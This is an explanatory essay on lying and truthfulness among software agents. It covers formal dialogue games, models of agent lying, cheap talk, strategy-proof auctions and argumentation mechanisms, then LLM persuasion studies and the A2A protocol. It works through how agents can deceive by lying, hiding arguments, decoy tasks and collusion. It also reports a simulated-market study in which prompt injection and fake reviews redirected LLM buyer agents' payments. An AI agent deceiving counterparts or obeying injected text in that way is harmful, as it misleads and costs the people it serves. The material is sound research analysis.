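The rules affect how easily a liar can change its story. A commitment store may keep an old statement until the speaker retracts it, or it may keep only the latest of two contradictory statements. Under the second rule, a seller can replace a false claim with its opposite, and the store keeps no record of the false one.

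### What an agent may assert and accept

*Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) defines games with four kinds of move: *assert*, *accept*, *challenge* and *question*. Asserting or accepting a statement adds it to the speaker's store. Challenges and questions leave both stores unchanged, and there is no move for retracting a statement.

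Whether an agent may assert something depends on its arguments. An argument is a pair `(S, p)`, where p is a claim and S is a set of grounds. The grounds must be consistent, and p must follow from them but not from any smaller set of them. An agent can take its grounds from its own beliefs or from the other agent's store.

Beliefs have levels of strength, and an argument is as strong as its weakest ground. One argument undercuts another if its conclusion is that one of the other's grounds is false. An argument is acceptable if it is stronger than every argument that undercuts it, or if other acceptable arguments defeat the undercutters it is not stronger than.

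Parsons and colleagues use these ideas to define three attitudes to asserting and three to accepting:

| Test for p | Agent that asserts only what passes | Agent that accepts only what passes |
|---|---|---|
| There is an argument for p | Confident | Credulous |
| There is an argument for p and no stronger one for ¬p | Careful | Cautious |
| There is an acceptable argument for p | Thoughtful | Sceptical |

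Their earlier paper, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002), in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, had only the confident and thoughtful attitudes to asserting.

Suppose the van seller has these beliefs, with level 1 the strongest:

```
Level 1:  passed              the van passed its inspection in March
          grinds              the gearbox has started to grind
          grinds → ¬sound     a gearbox that grinds is not sound
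Level 2:  passed → sound      a van that passed has a sound gearbox
```

The seller has a level 2 argument that the gearbox is sound and a level 1 argument that it isn't. A confident seller may assert `sound` anyway. A careful seller may not, because the argument against it is stronger. A thoughtful seller may not either, because the grinding also undercuts the belief that a van that passed has a sound gearbox.

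The careful and thoughtful attitudes can permit different assertions. Suppose the seller's only evidence that the gearbox is sound is a garage's report, and it has stronger evidence that the report is a forgery. A careful seller may still assert that the gearbox is sound, because it has no argument that the gearbox is faulty, but a thoughtful seller may not. Suppose instead that the seller hears grinding, which outweighs the report, but has even stronger evidence that the noise doesn't come from the gearbox. A thoughtful seller may now assert that the gearbox is sound, because it can defeat the argument for a fault, while a careful seller may not, because that argument is still stronger than the one from the report.

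### A persuasion dialogue, move by move

In the persuasion protocol, the first agent asserts a claim it wants the second to accept. The second agent accepts the claim if its attitude allows, asserts the opposite if it can, and otherwise challenges the claim. The first agent must answer a challenge with its grounds for the claim, and the second then considers each ground in the same way. An agent that can't make the required move concedes.

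Let the seller be confident. The buyer is thoughtful and sceptical but knows nothing about this gearbox.

| Move | Added to the seller's store | Added to the buyer's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seller asserts `sound` | `sound` | Nothing |
| 2. Buyer challenges `sound` | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3. Seller asserts its grounds | `passed`, `passed → sound` | Nothing |
| 4. Buyer accepts `passed` | Nothing | `passed` |
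| 5. Buyer accepts `passed → sound` | Nothing | `passed → sound` |
| 6. Buyer accepts `sound` | Nothing | `sound` |

At the end, both stores contain the same three statements and the seller has won. The buyer did everything a sceptical agent should, but it could check the seller's argument only against its own beliefs and the seller's store, and neither included the grinding. If a mechanic had told the buyer about the noise, the buyer would have answered move 1 by asserting `¬sound`. A seller with a cautious or sceptical attitude would have had to accept that claim, because its own beliefs support it.

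Parsons and colleagues say that an agent misleads another if it convinces the other of something it would not accept itself. An agent that is both careful and cautious, or both thoughtful and sceptical, can't do this, because it applies the same test to its own claims as to those of other agents. But a credulous agent can't mislead anyone either, since it would accept any claim for which it has an argument. If the seller above were credulous, it would not count as having misled the buyer, though the buyer would be no better off.

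They also conclude that an agent can convince a sceptical one of a claim only if the two agents' combined arguments include an acceptable argument for it. The van dialogue appears to be a counterexample. The seller's argument about the grinding defeats its argument from the inspection, so the two agents together have no acceptable argument for `sound`, yet the sceptical buyer accepts it. The conclusion would hold if the seller had to reveal its arguments against the claim, but the protocol only requires it to give grounds that support the claim.

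### How dialogues end, and what they settle

Parsons and colleagues prove that every dialogue under their protocols terminates, assuming that each agent has finitely many beliefs and that the dialogue ends as soon as an agent repeats a move. The number of moves in a persuasion dialogue grows at most in proportion to the size of the larger of the two agents' sets of beliefs. The agents also have to agree on how strong each belief is and keep those levels fixed throughout, which would be difficult for a buyer and a seller.

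The drawback of this guarantee is that a buyer with a stronger argument against the claim may never have to reveal it, so the seller gets no chance to answer it. Parsons and colleagues call this forced ending rather unnatural. A persuader also carries the burden of proof, and fails if the arguments on each side are equally strong. Under the repetition rule, a seller under pressure can leave the dialogue by repeating an earlier move. It gives up on persuading the buyer, but doesn't have to answer any more challenges.

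The outcome depends on the attitudes too. A thoughtful and sceptical agent convinces another of the same kind only if the claim is acceptable to both at the end of the dialogue. Acceptability depends on what each agent knows by then, so two such agents can still agree on something that their pooled knowledge would defeat, as Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) show in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*. Suppose the van's seller knows that nobody has ever changed the gearbox oil, and the buyer knows that this model's gearbox fails without fresh oil. Neither has the whole argument against the gearbox, so the seller honestly asserts that it is sound and the buyer accepts.

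The order of arguments can also change the result, so a shrewd seller would plan which to give first. In another of their proofs, an agent has two arguments for its conclusion, and its opponent accepts the conclusion if the agent starts with the right one. Starting with the other gives the opponent a statement that undermines both arguments, and the agent then fails even if it switches to the one that would have worked.

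Parsons and colleagues note that designers who want agents with rhetorical skill can welcome the effect of order, while those who want the protocol to stop agents from misleading each other will want the outcome to depend only on what the agents know. They prove that order stops mattering exactly when the claims agents accept are those that their pooled beliefs make acceptable. A simple way to achieve this is to have both agents state everything they believe, but that takes a lot of communication and computing. It also relies on each agent to disclose its beliefs honestly, though later designers looked for debates in which an agent gains nothing by hiding an argument.

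### The cost of checking an argument

Even finding an argument can take a long time. To find one for a claim, an agent has to pick a consistent set of beliefs and check that the claim follows from it. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra belief, and each set may need a truth-table check. Parsons and colleagues prove that deciding whether an argument exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Computer scientists think that such problems would remain hard even for someone who could solve every NP-complete problem instantly.

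Deciding whether anything undercuts a given argument is just as hard. Thoughtful and sceptical agents must also work out what undercuts the undercutters. The attitudes that protect against misleading claims therefore take the most computation, which gives a designer short of computing time a reason to build confident agents. Parsons and colleagues defend the confident attitude on the grounds that an agent can assert what seems reasonable and examine it properly only if somebody objects.

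These are worst-case results for classical propositional logic. Most of the difficulty comes from checking whether one statement follows from others. This check is fast in simpler languages such as Horn clauses, where every rule has the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one", but an agent restricted to such a language can express less.

### What a lie costs

A duty to give grounds seems to make lying harder, since a liar needs false grounds as well as a false claim. Sklar, Parsons and Davies (2004), in *When is it okay to lie?*, worked out what an agent would need in order to lie in these dialogue games. They wanted agents to be able to lie because lies can be useful. A teacher may assert a wrong answer so that a student will object and explain the right one, and a car buyer may understate her budget so that the dealer doesn't raise the price.

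In their model, an agent M that wants to lie to an agent U keeps a justification set `J_M`. This contains false statements that M doesn't believe but has ready to defend its lies. Let `Σ_M` be M's beliefs, `CS_U` the store of agent U, and `Acc(X)` the acceptable arguments that one can build from X. The conditions for asserting p are then:

```
Honest:  (S, p)   ∈ Acc(Σ_M ∪ CS_U)

Lie:     (S′, ¬p) ∈ Acc(Σ_M ∪ CS_U)
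         (S, p)   ∈ Acc(Σ_M ∪ CS_U ∪ J_M)
```

An agent that lies about p has an acceptable argument that p is false, and it can argue acceptably for p only by using its false statements. For example, the seller could claim that the gearbox is sound because a garage replaced it in April. Its justification set would contain the claim that the gearbox was replaced and the rule that a new gearbox is sound. The seller would send the lie as an ordinary *assert*. Sklar and colleagues point out that a separate move for lying would give the lie away.

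An agent tells a direct lie when it asserts something despite knowing a stronger argument for the opposite. It tells an indirect lie when it has an argument for its claim but disbelieves one of the argument's grounds. By the first definition, the confident seller in the persuasion dialogue lied about the gearbox, even though the confident attitude allowed the assertion and the seller invented nothing.

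Sklar and colleagues argue that inventing grounds is in general no harder than finding true ones, and may be considerably easier in the short term. This seems right, since an honest agent has to search its beliefs for an argument while a liar can make one up. The liar can even use the claim as its own ground, which Sklar and colleagues call a barefaced lie. The rules of Parsons and colleagues also allow this, because any statement follows from itself. A buyer with no information of its own may have no argument against such a reply.

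A lie can cause the liar trouble later, because each challenge may force it to add more false statements to its store, and any of them may conflict with something true it wants to say afterwards. Suppose the seller has already said, to show how reliable the van is, that no garage has worked on it since March. If the game forbids contradictions, the seller can't then claim that a garage replaced the gearbox in April without retracting its earlier statement, and a buyer who sees the retraction will probably ask about it. Sklar and colleagues also suggest keeping a separate justification set for each listener, so that the liar remembers what it has told each of them.

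A contradiction rule is optional, however. Parsons and colleagues don't include one in their protocols, and they note that an agent might be able to assert either a claim or its negation. Such a rule catches only stories that contradict themselves. A seller that had planned the April replacement from the start would have said nothing about garages, and its false story would pass. The rule also creates work for honest agents, which have to retract a statement whenever they learn it was wrong.

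Misleading the buyer through half-truths or silence is even easier, because a seller that mentions only the March inspection needs no false grounds. In an information-seeking dialogue, the buyer can respond by asking directly whether the gearbox is sound. The seller must then assert that it is, assert that it isn't, or reply `U`, which means that it can't give an answer, for whatever reason. Nobody may challenge `U`, and it ends the dialogue, so the seller can hide the fault without giving a reason. A careful buyer might still take `U` as a sign that something is wrong.

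Some games also commit agents to any statement they don't explicitly challenge. In one such game, described in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), unchallenged statements without conflicts become part of the group's agreement at the end. This saves messages when experts cooperate, but among competitors, a false statement that everyone overlooked would be recorded as agreed by all.

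### Can anyone check an agent's attitude?

The attitudes belong to the agent, not the protocol. Parsons and colleagues leave the choice of moves to "some decision-making apparatus in the agent" and say that their results do "not prevent one agent lying to another". So an observer who wants to rely on these results has to find out which attitude an agent actually follows.

When an agent answers a challenge with consistent grounds from which its claim follows, an observer can tell from the messages that it has produced an argument, as a confident agent must, but not whether it believes those grounds. The tests for careful and thoughtful agents are harder to check because they require that the agent's private beliefs contain no argument that defeats the claim. The public stores can reveal a breach if they happen to hold such an argument, but they can't show that an agent complies.

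An auditor with access to the agent's program could in principle decide whether each assertion was acceptable, because the agent's beliefs are a finite list of propositional formulas, as in Wooldridge's verifiable example. The complexity results show that the check could take a very long time. As with Jason's belief base, a programmer could also defeat the audit by storing false entries, in this case the justification set, among the agent's beliefs.

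A public store at least keeps a record of what the agent has said. In *Elenchus* (2026), a system in which a language model questions a user's claims, every commitment and challenge is a separate entry on the code-hosting site GitHub, whose history anyone with access can trace. If a seller's commitments were stored this way, the seller couldn't change its story without leaving a record.

### Language models in a persuasion game

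Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, tested language models under rules of this kind. Their platform, PERSUASIO, uses a persuasion game by Henry Prakken with six moves: *claim*, *why*, *since*, *question*, *concede* and *retract*. Debaters wrote up to five sentences of ordinary prose per turn. A language model labelled each sentence as one of these moves and updated the commitment stores. A debate ended when one side conceded the other's opening claim or retracted its own. Debates that went past 40 turns, or past 30 minutes if a human took part, were draws.

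The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model debated alone, as a team of specialised agents, and as a team that could also look up arguments. They held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, 144 of them between two models. Robinson and colleagues then ranked all 22 debaters by who won under the rules, and again by 9,702 human judgements comparing how persuasive excerpts were.

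The nine language-model systems took the top nine places in the human judgements. They did substantially worse under the rules of the game, and the students were competitive with them. Working in teams and looking up arguments widened the gap.

Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between fluent rhetoric and logical strength. Another explanation is that the models may have conceded or retracted more readily than the students. A debater loses only by doing one of these, so one that never does either can't lose, however bad its arguments. The rankings are also uncertain. The students filled only 60 places in the debates in total, fewer than five each on average, and the people judging the excerpts agreed only slightly better than chance (0.188 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The models were also well behind the best available when the study appeared.

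Robinson and colleagues assigned each debater a left-wing or right-wing position, and the students agreed to argue for both. The commitment stores therefore recorded what the debaters had to defend, whether or not they believed it, so the experiment did not measure lying.

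## Protocols that make lying unprofitable

An agent that represents a firm has the job of saying what serves the firm, whether or not it believes it. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, takes this as given. The designer chooses the consequences of each message so that a self-interested agent does best by telling the truth. A protocol with this property is called incentive-compatible, and it doesn't require the designer to inspect an agent's beliefs or ask it to be sincere.

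### What agents reveal when lying is free

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication without rules that make lying unprofitable. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver acts on the sender's report. Economists call such communication cheap talk when sending a message doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff and nobody can check whether the message is true.

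Suppose a garage's agent knows how worn a van's gearbox is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The van's owner considers every value equally likely. The owner wants to spend exactly as much as the wear requires, and the garage wants the owner to spend slightly more. If m is the wear, y the spending and b the garage's bias, their payoffs are:

```
Owner:    −(y − m)²
Garage:   −(y − m − b)²
```

Exact reports can't last. If the owner believed them, the garage would add b to every figure. An owner who expected this would subtract b, and the garage would then add more. Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the true value lies in. For b = 1/20, the most informative equilibrium has three messages:

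| Message | True wear | Owner spends |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Moderate | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| Heavy | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The owner spends the midpoint of each interval, which is the owner's best guess. At a cut-point, the garage must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. For example, when the wear is 0.133, the garage would like the owner to spend 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.300. Each interval must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.2. A fourth interval wouldn't fit, because the widths would add up to more than 1.

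A bias of 1/100 allows up to seven distinct messages, but a bias of 1/4 or more doesn't allow even two, so the garage's reports convey nothing. At any level of bias, the owner can also ignore the garage, which then has no reason to be informative.

The garage never lies in the three-message equilibrium, since the wear is heavy whenever the garage says it is. Its reports are only vague, and they get vaguer as the wear increases, but they still cut the owner's average squared error by about four fifths.

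Asking a second garage can help. Lu (2017) finds that several senders still convey only part of the information, but that it is better to consult senders with small, opposite biases. *Noisy talk* reports that a small amount of random communication error can leave both sides better off at almost every level of bias.

### Paying the second-lowest bid

The owner in this model does whatever seems best after hearing the report. A protocol can instead commit the receiver to a rule in advance. Suppose a shop uses a contract net to offer a job to three contractors and hires the lowest bidder. The contractors' costs are €40, €55 and €70.

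If the shop pays the winner its own bid, the €40 contractor earns nothing by bidding honestly. If it expects the next bid to be €55, it can bid €54 and earn €14. But if it wrongly expects €62 and bids €61, it may lose the job to the €55 contractor, and the shop then hires somebody whose costs are €15 higher.

Now suppose the shop pays the winner the second-lowest bid. Economists call this a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey. If everyone is honest, the €40 contractor wins, receives €55 and earns €15.

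No contractor can gain by misstating its costs. Let c be a contractor's cost and r the lowest bid among its rivals. If the contractor wins, it receives r and earns r − c, whatever it bid. It therefore wants to win when r is above c and lose when r is below c, and bidding c achieves that. A higher bid changes the result only if r lies between c and the bid, and then the contractor loses a profitable job. A lower bid changes the result only if r lies between the bid and c, and then the contractor wins a job that costs more than it pays.

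The contractor doesn't need to know anything about its rivals, or even assume they are honest. Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it is best whatever the others do. They call a protocol strategy-proof if telling the truth is a dominant strategy.

The shop pays €55 for a job that costs €40, but it would probably have paid about €54 even if the auction had paid winners their own bids. A bigger problem is that if only the shop sees the bids, it can cheat by inventing one of €41 and paying the winner that. Contractors who suspect this will start to overstate their costs again, so somebody else has to hold the bids, such as the operator of an electronic institution.

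### The revelation principle

In the auction, each contractor reports its cost and does best by reporting it truthfully. According to the revelation principle, designers lose nothing by considering only protocols like this, because any outcome that agents reach in equilibrium under some protocol can also be reached under one where they report their private information directly and have no reason to lie.

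To see why, take any protocol in equilibrium and add a program that asks each agent for its private information and then plays the agent's old strategy on its behalf. In the auction that pays winners their own bids, the program would ask the €40 contractor for its cost and submit the inflated bid the contractor would have chosen. If the contractor lied, the program would play a strategy suited to some other cost. The contractor could already have played that strategy in the original auction, where it would have done no better than with its own.

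The principle doesn't make new outcomes possible. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) also point out in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* that a truthful protocol keeps the agents simple but may itself have to be complicated.

### Two postmen and their letters

Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine companies meeting to choose a protocol for their agents and asking which protocols are immune to deception. They found that the answer depends on the kind of task. In their best-known example, which also appears in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994), two postmen meet at the post office and may exchange letters before setting out. Each must return to the office and cares only about walking as little as possible. The postmen choose the deal that maximises the product of the distances they save.

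Suppose the streets form a loop 8 units long. Postman A has one letter for the bakery, 1 unit from the office, and one for the mill, 3 units away in the other direction. Postman B has a letter for the church, at the far side of the loop. Each would walk 8 units alone, but one of them can deliver all three letters by walking the loop once. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who goes, and each expects to walk 4 units.

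A can do better by hiding the bakery letter. It then seems to need to walk only 6 units, for the mill, so it can't be expected to agree to a round of 8. The only deal that saves any walking is for B to deliver to both the mill and the church, which takes B no farther than working alone. A then secretly walks 2 units to the bakery and back.

A postman can also invent a letter. Suppose postmen A and B both have letters for an inn, a round trip of 2 units, and for a farm in the opposite direction, a round trip of 4. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who goes to the inn, and each expects to walk 3 units. If A claims to have another letter for a house 3 units beyond the inn, the sensible deal sends A towards the inn and B to the farm. A then walks only 2 units, because the letter for the house doesn't exist.

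Both lies exploit the small number of ways to divide the letters. One remedy is an all-or-nothing deal, in which a lottery decides who delivers everything. If `c_A` and `c_B` are the distances that the postmen claim they would walk alone, and T is the length of the joint round, A's chance of having to do all the work is:

```
p_A = 1/2 + (c_A − c_B) / 2T
```

This formula splits the declared savings equally, so a postman that claims to bring more work is more likely to have to do it. If A hides the bakery letter, it has a 3/8 chance of walking the full 8 units and otherwise walks 2, for an average of 4.25, compared with 4 if it had been honest. With the invented letter, A has a 3/4 chance of walking the real round of 6 units, for an average of 4.5 instead of 3.

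Lotteries don't prevent every lie. A task domain is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately, as with the postmen. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that such domains often allow profitable "decoy" lies, in which an agent invents a task that it can produce if asked, for example by writing a letter on the spot.

A decoy can work, for example, on a small map with seven streets, each 1 unit long. They connect the office to X, Y and Z, Z to X and Y, and D to X and Y. A has letters for X and Y, and B has one for Z. Alone, A would walk 4 units and B would walk 2, and a joint round for all the letters takes 4. If A is honest, it has a 3/4 chance of having to do the whole round, so it expects to walk 3 units. If A adds a decoy letter for D, it would still need only 4 units alone, because it can pass D on the way from X to Y, but the joint round grows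 to 5. A's chance of having to do everything falls to 7/10, and if that happens, A skips its own decoy and walks 4 units, so it now expects to walk 2.8. B's expected walk rises from 1 unit to 1.5.

This can't happen in concave domains, where adding a task to a larger set never costs more than adding it to a smaller set within it. Maps without loops are an example. There, a decoy lengthens the liar's own declared round by at least as much as the joint round, so it never reduces the liar's chance of doing all the work. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conclude that no lie is profitable in concave domains with all-or-nothing deals:

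| Type of deal | Type of tasks | Hiding a task | Inventing a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed division | Subadditive or concave | Can pay | Can pay |
| All-or-nothing lottery | Subadditive | Does not pay | Can pay with a decoy |
| All-or-nothing lottery | Concave | Does not pay | Does not pay |

The results on hidden tasks seem to depend on counting a hidden task as a separate cost. Suppose two agents pay 1 for each city they connect to by fax. A has faxes for four cities, and B has faxes for two of the same four. If A is honest, it has a 3/4 chance of making all four calls, so its expected cost is 3. If it hides its fax for one of the shared cities, that chance falls to 5/8. When A makes all the calls, it calls the hidden city on B's behalf. Otherwise it makes only the hidden call. Its expected cost is then 2.875, so lying saves it 0.125, even though these tasks are concave.

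Zlotkin and Rosenschein also assume that someone can enforce the agreed deal. Without enforcement, a postman that loses the lottery could refuse to deliver the letters.

### Debates in which hiding an argument does not pay

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from "verifiable disclosure", in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, applied the second assumption to debates. They assume an outside verifier can tell whether an agent really has an argument and removes any agent that makes one up.

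Their protocol replaces the turns of a dialogue game with a single step. All agents reveal their arguments at once, and a judge works out which to accept. The judge accepts every argument that no other argument defeats, rejects the arguments that these defeat, and repeats the process with what is left. Rahwan and Larson give an abstract example with five arguments, which could arise in the sale of a van as follows:

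| Argument | Who has it | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I tightened the heat shield, and the grinding noise continued | Seller | 2 |
| 2. The grinding comes from a loose heat shield | Previous driver | 3 |
| 3. The gearbox grinds, so it is failing | Mechanic | 4 and 5 |
| 4. The gearbox is sound | Seller | None |
| 5. The van will need no repairs this year | Seller | None |

If everyone reveals everything, the judge accepts arguments 1 and 3, and the seller gets one of its three arguments accepted. If the seller hides argument 1, nothing defeats the heat-shield explanation. The judge then accepts arguments 2, 4 and 5, including both of the seller's claims about the van.

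Rahwan and Larson consider agents that want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. They prove that full disclosure is a dominant strategy for all such agents exactly when no agent has arguments that defeat one another, directly or indirectly. One argument indirectly defeats another if a chain of an odd number of defeats leads from the first to the second. The seller's arguments fail this condition because a chain of three defeats leads from argument 1 to argument 4.

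Most people in a dispute care more about one conclusion than about how many arguments they win. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé's *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* therefore gives each agent a single "focal" argument that it wants accepted. Disclosing its arguments is then a dominant strategy for an agent if none of them directly or indirectly defeats the focal one. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the seller also had proof that the mechanic had examined a different van, the seller would win with or without argument 1 and would gain nothing by hiding it.

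Rahwan and colleagues also consider the case where there is no outside verifier and agents can invent arguments. Truth-telling remains a dominant strategy if it is also true that no argument an agent lacks would directly or indirectly defend its focal argument. This condition will rarely hold in a market, because a seller could almost always think of a helpful falsehood, such as claiming that the gearbox was replaced in April.

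The condition on hidden arguments is also hard to meet. It concerns what the agents know, which the designer doesn't control, and a seller that knows about a fault has an argument that violates it. The protocol is therefore most reliable when no agent knows anything that would damage its own case. Pan, Larson and Rahwan, in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, look for similar conditions under another rule for accepting arguments.

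### When truth stops paying

The proof for the second-price auction covers only contractors acting alone, so it doesn't rule out collusion. The €55 contractor expects to lose anyway and can raise its bid to €70 at no cost. The winner then receives €70 instead of €55, and the two can share the extra €15.

One firm can do something similar by bidding under several names. This can help when there are several jobs, but not when there is only one, because an extra bid then either changes nothing or lowers the firm's own payment. Suppose the shop needs two crates moved, and one courier offers to move both for €100 but won't move just one. A rival can move both for €90. The usual extension of the second-price rule pays each winner the lowest total cost available without that winner, minus what the other winners bid. If the rival bids honestly, it wins and receives €100.

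If the rival registers as two couriers that each bid €10 for one crate, both names win. If either name were absent, the shop would have to pay €100 for the package, so each name receives €100 − €10 = €90. The shop pays €180 in total for work it could have had for €100. Free registration therefore undermines payment rules as well as letting agents escape sanctions for broken commitments.

A designer can also be wrong about what agents want. The auction proof assumes that a contractor cares only about its profit on this job. A new contractor may bid below cost to build a reputation or drive out a rival. One that expects to work for the shop again may overstate its cost to hide how low a price it could accept next time.

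Facts about the world are harder to elicit than costs. A contractor that understates its cost may have to do the job at a loss, but a seller that calls a failing gearbox sound doesn't bear the loss. Suppose a marketplace pays sellers different amounts for reporting a gearbox "sound" or "failing". If nobody ever checks, every seller will choose the report that pays more, whatever the gearbox's condition. Comparing reports from several inspectors can help, but the inspectors may agree on a lie.

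A later check can make the seller's payoff depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose that saying the gearbox is sound raises the van's price by €800, but the seller must pay for a €1,500 repair if the gearbox breaks within a month. If a failing gearbox breaks in that time nine times out of ten, the false claim costs the seller €1,350 on average, which is more than the €800 it gains. If a sound one breaks one time in fifty, the true claim costs only €30 on average. This works only if somebody can establish that the gearbox broke and make the seller pay.

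### Language-model agents in a simulated market

These proofs also assume that agents choose well, which language models may not do. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The agents can search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. The customers' agents had instructions to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, all with invented data, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

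Bansal and colleagues tested how easily false claims misled the buyers by adding such claims to some businesses' descriptions. They compared an honest control with five types of manipulation: fake awards and certificates, invented customer reviews, alarming claims about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent. They then counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative businesses.

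Manipulation had almost no effect on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the manipulative businesses typically averaged less than one payment, though strong prompt injection raised the average to 1.6 for Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, did much worse, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the manipulator. Fake credentials and reviews also won extra payments from the two open models.

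Under the same protocol, false advertising was therefore profitable against some buyers and nearly worthless against others. The experiment doesn't measure how often language-model sellers would choose to lie, because the researchers wrote the false claims themselves. The agents also didn't learn from earlier sales, so a seller couldn't lose customers by getting a bad reputation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

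The order of offers had a large effect on every model. Buyers chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 compared offers best in the contractor market, but even there it chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses in such a market may gain more from replying quickly than from improving their prices or quality.

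This bias would also defeat a second-price rule. An honest low bid is worth making because it wins the job, but it won't win if the buyer has already accepted an earlier offer. The contract net's deadline would help if the buyer's agent had to wait for it, and a simple program could then choose the lowest bid. But the program would still have to rely on a restaurant's own claim that it has outdoor seating.

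## What the protocols for language-model agents specify

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that agents from different firms use to find each other and hand over tasks. An agent describes itself in a public file called an Agent Card, which is where a restaurant's agent would claim that the restaurant has outdoor seating. A2A has detailed rules on how to send a message and report progress, but none on whether the message is true.

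Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* dates version 1.0 to 12 March 2026 and the project's move to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation, to 17 August.

It is harder to tell how much agents use A2A. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports backing from over 150 organisations, built-in support on the Google, Amazon and Microsoft clouds, and production use in supply chains and finance. These are the project's own claims, and they don't include a count of tasks. Corti's *What is the A2A Protocol* and Vectara's *A2A Protocol* document interfaces that outside agents can call, but these interfaces implement version 0.3, and programs written for 0.3 must be changed before they can read 1.0 messages. FIPA's standard also had dozens of declared users when it was not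 yet widely deployed.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed, connects a model to tools and data rather than to other agents. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) explains that an application contains an MCP client, which communicates with servers that each offer functions such as retrieving data or running a tool. A courier's agent might accept a job through A2A and look up a van's position through MCP. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), from the standards body Ecma International, defines a common envelope for messages in ordinary language and leaves their interpretation to the agents.

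### Cards, messages, tasks and artifacts

In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agent that asks for work is the client and the agent that does it is the server. They exchange four main kinds of object:

- **Agent Card:** the server's description of itself. It gives a name, an address, technical capabilities, login requirements and a list of skills. Each skill has a name, a description in prose and some tags.
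- **Message:** one communication, with an identifier, a role that marks the sender as client or server, and one or more parts. A part contains text, a file, a link or structured data.
- **Task:** a unit of work, with an identifier that the server assigns, a current state and, optionally, a history of messages.
- **Artifact:** something the task produced, such as a report or a receipt.

The client starts by sending a message. The server may answer a simple question directly or open a task, which moves through the states below.

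| State | What the client may do | What the server may do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Ask to cancel, or add messages if the server accepts them | Start work, ask for something or end the task |
| Working | The same | Send updates and artifacts, ask for something or end the task |
| Input required | Supply the information or ask to cancel | Continue once it has the information |
| Authorisation required | Grant, negotiate or refuse the permission | Continue once it has the permission |
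| Completed, failed, canceled or rejected | Read the task or start a new one | Nothing more on this task |

The four states in the last row are terminal. If the client sends a message to a task in one of them, the server returns an error. Apart from this, the specification doesn't restrict which state may follow which. In one of its examples, a client asks about the weather and the server's first response is a completed task.

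In A2A, the server keeps the official copy of a task's state, and only the server can change it. This avoids the confusion that a late cancellation causes in FIPA's contract net. If a courier's server completes a delivery task just before the shop's cancellation arrives, the server replies that the task can no longer be cancelled, and both agents can see that it is completed. An electronic institution also has a single official state, but a neutral operator keeps it, whereas in A2A the courier keeps the official state of its own delivery.

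As the server, the courier also decides which messages to store in a task's history. Under the specification, clients must not rely on messages to deliver critical information. A shop that may later need to prove what the courier said should keep its own copy of the messages.

### From discovery to "completed"

Suppose a shop's agent needs a courier to move crate 7 to dock 3 by five o'clock. It knows a courier's web domain and fetches that courier's agent card from the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The table follows the task from there and lists, for each step, a statement that A2A does not test.

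| Step | Untested statement |
|---|---|
| 1. Shop reads the courier's card | The courier delivers anywhere in the city on the same day |
| 2. Shop sends its request | The crate is ready to collect |
| 3. Courier opens a task, sets it to "input required" and asks for the weight | It needs the weight in order to continue |
| 4. Shop answers | The crate weighs 40 kg |
| 5. Courier sets the task to "working" and adds a status message | The van has left the depot |
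| 6. Courier sends a receipt as an artifact | Somebody left the crate at dock 3 at 16:40 |
| 7. Courier sets the task to "completed" | The job has succeeded |

If the shop asks for the task at the end, it receives something like this:

```
{
  "id": "task-7",
  "contextId": "ctx-19",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
  "artifacts": [{
    "artifactId": "receipt-1",
    "name": "Delivery receipt",
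    "parts": [{"text": "Crate 7 left at dock 3 at 16:40."}]
  }]
}
```

Software can check a good deal of this exchange. The courier's server must check the shop's credentials and reject badly formed requests. The shop's program can check that the task has an identifier, that its state is one of the permitted values and that the artifact has at least one part. It can also quickly test some claims on the card. For example, if the card lists streaming but the server doesn't support it, the shop's first attempt to open a stream will fail.

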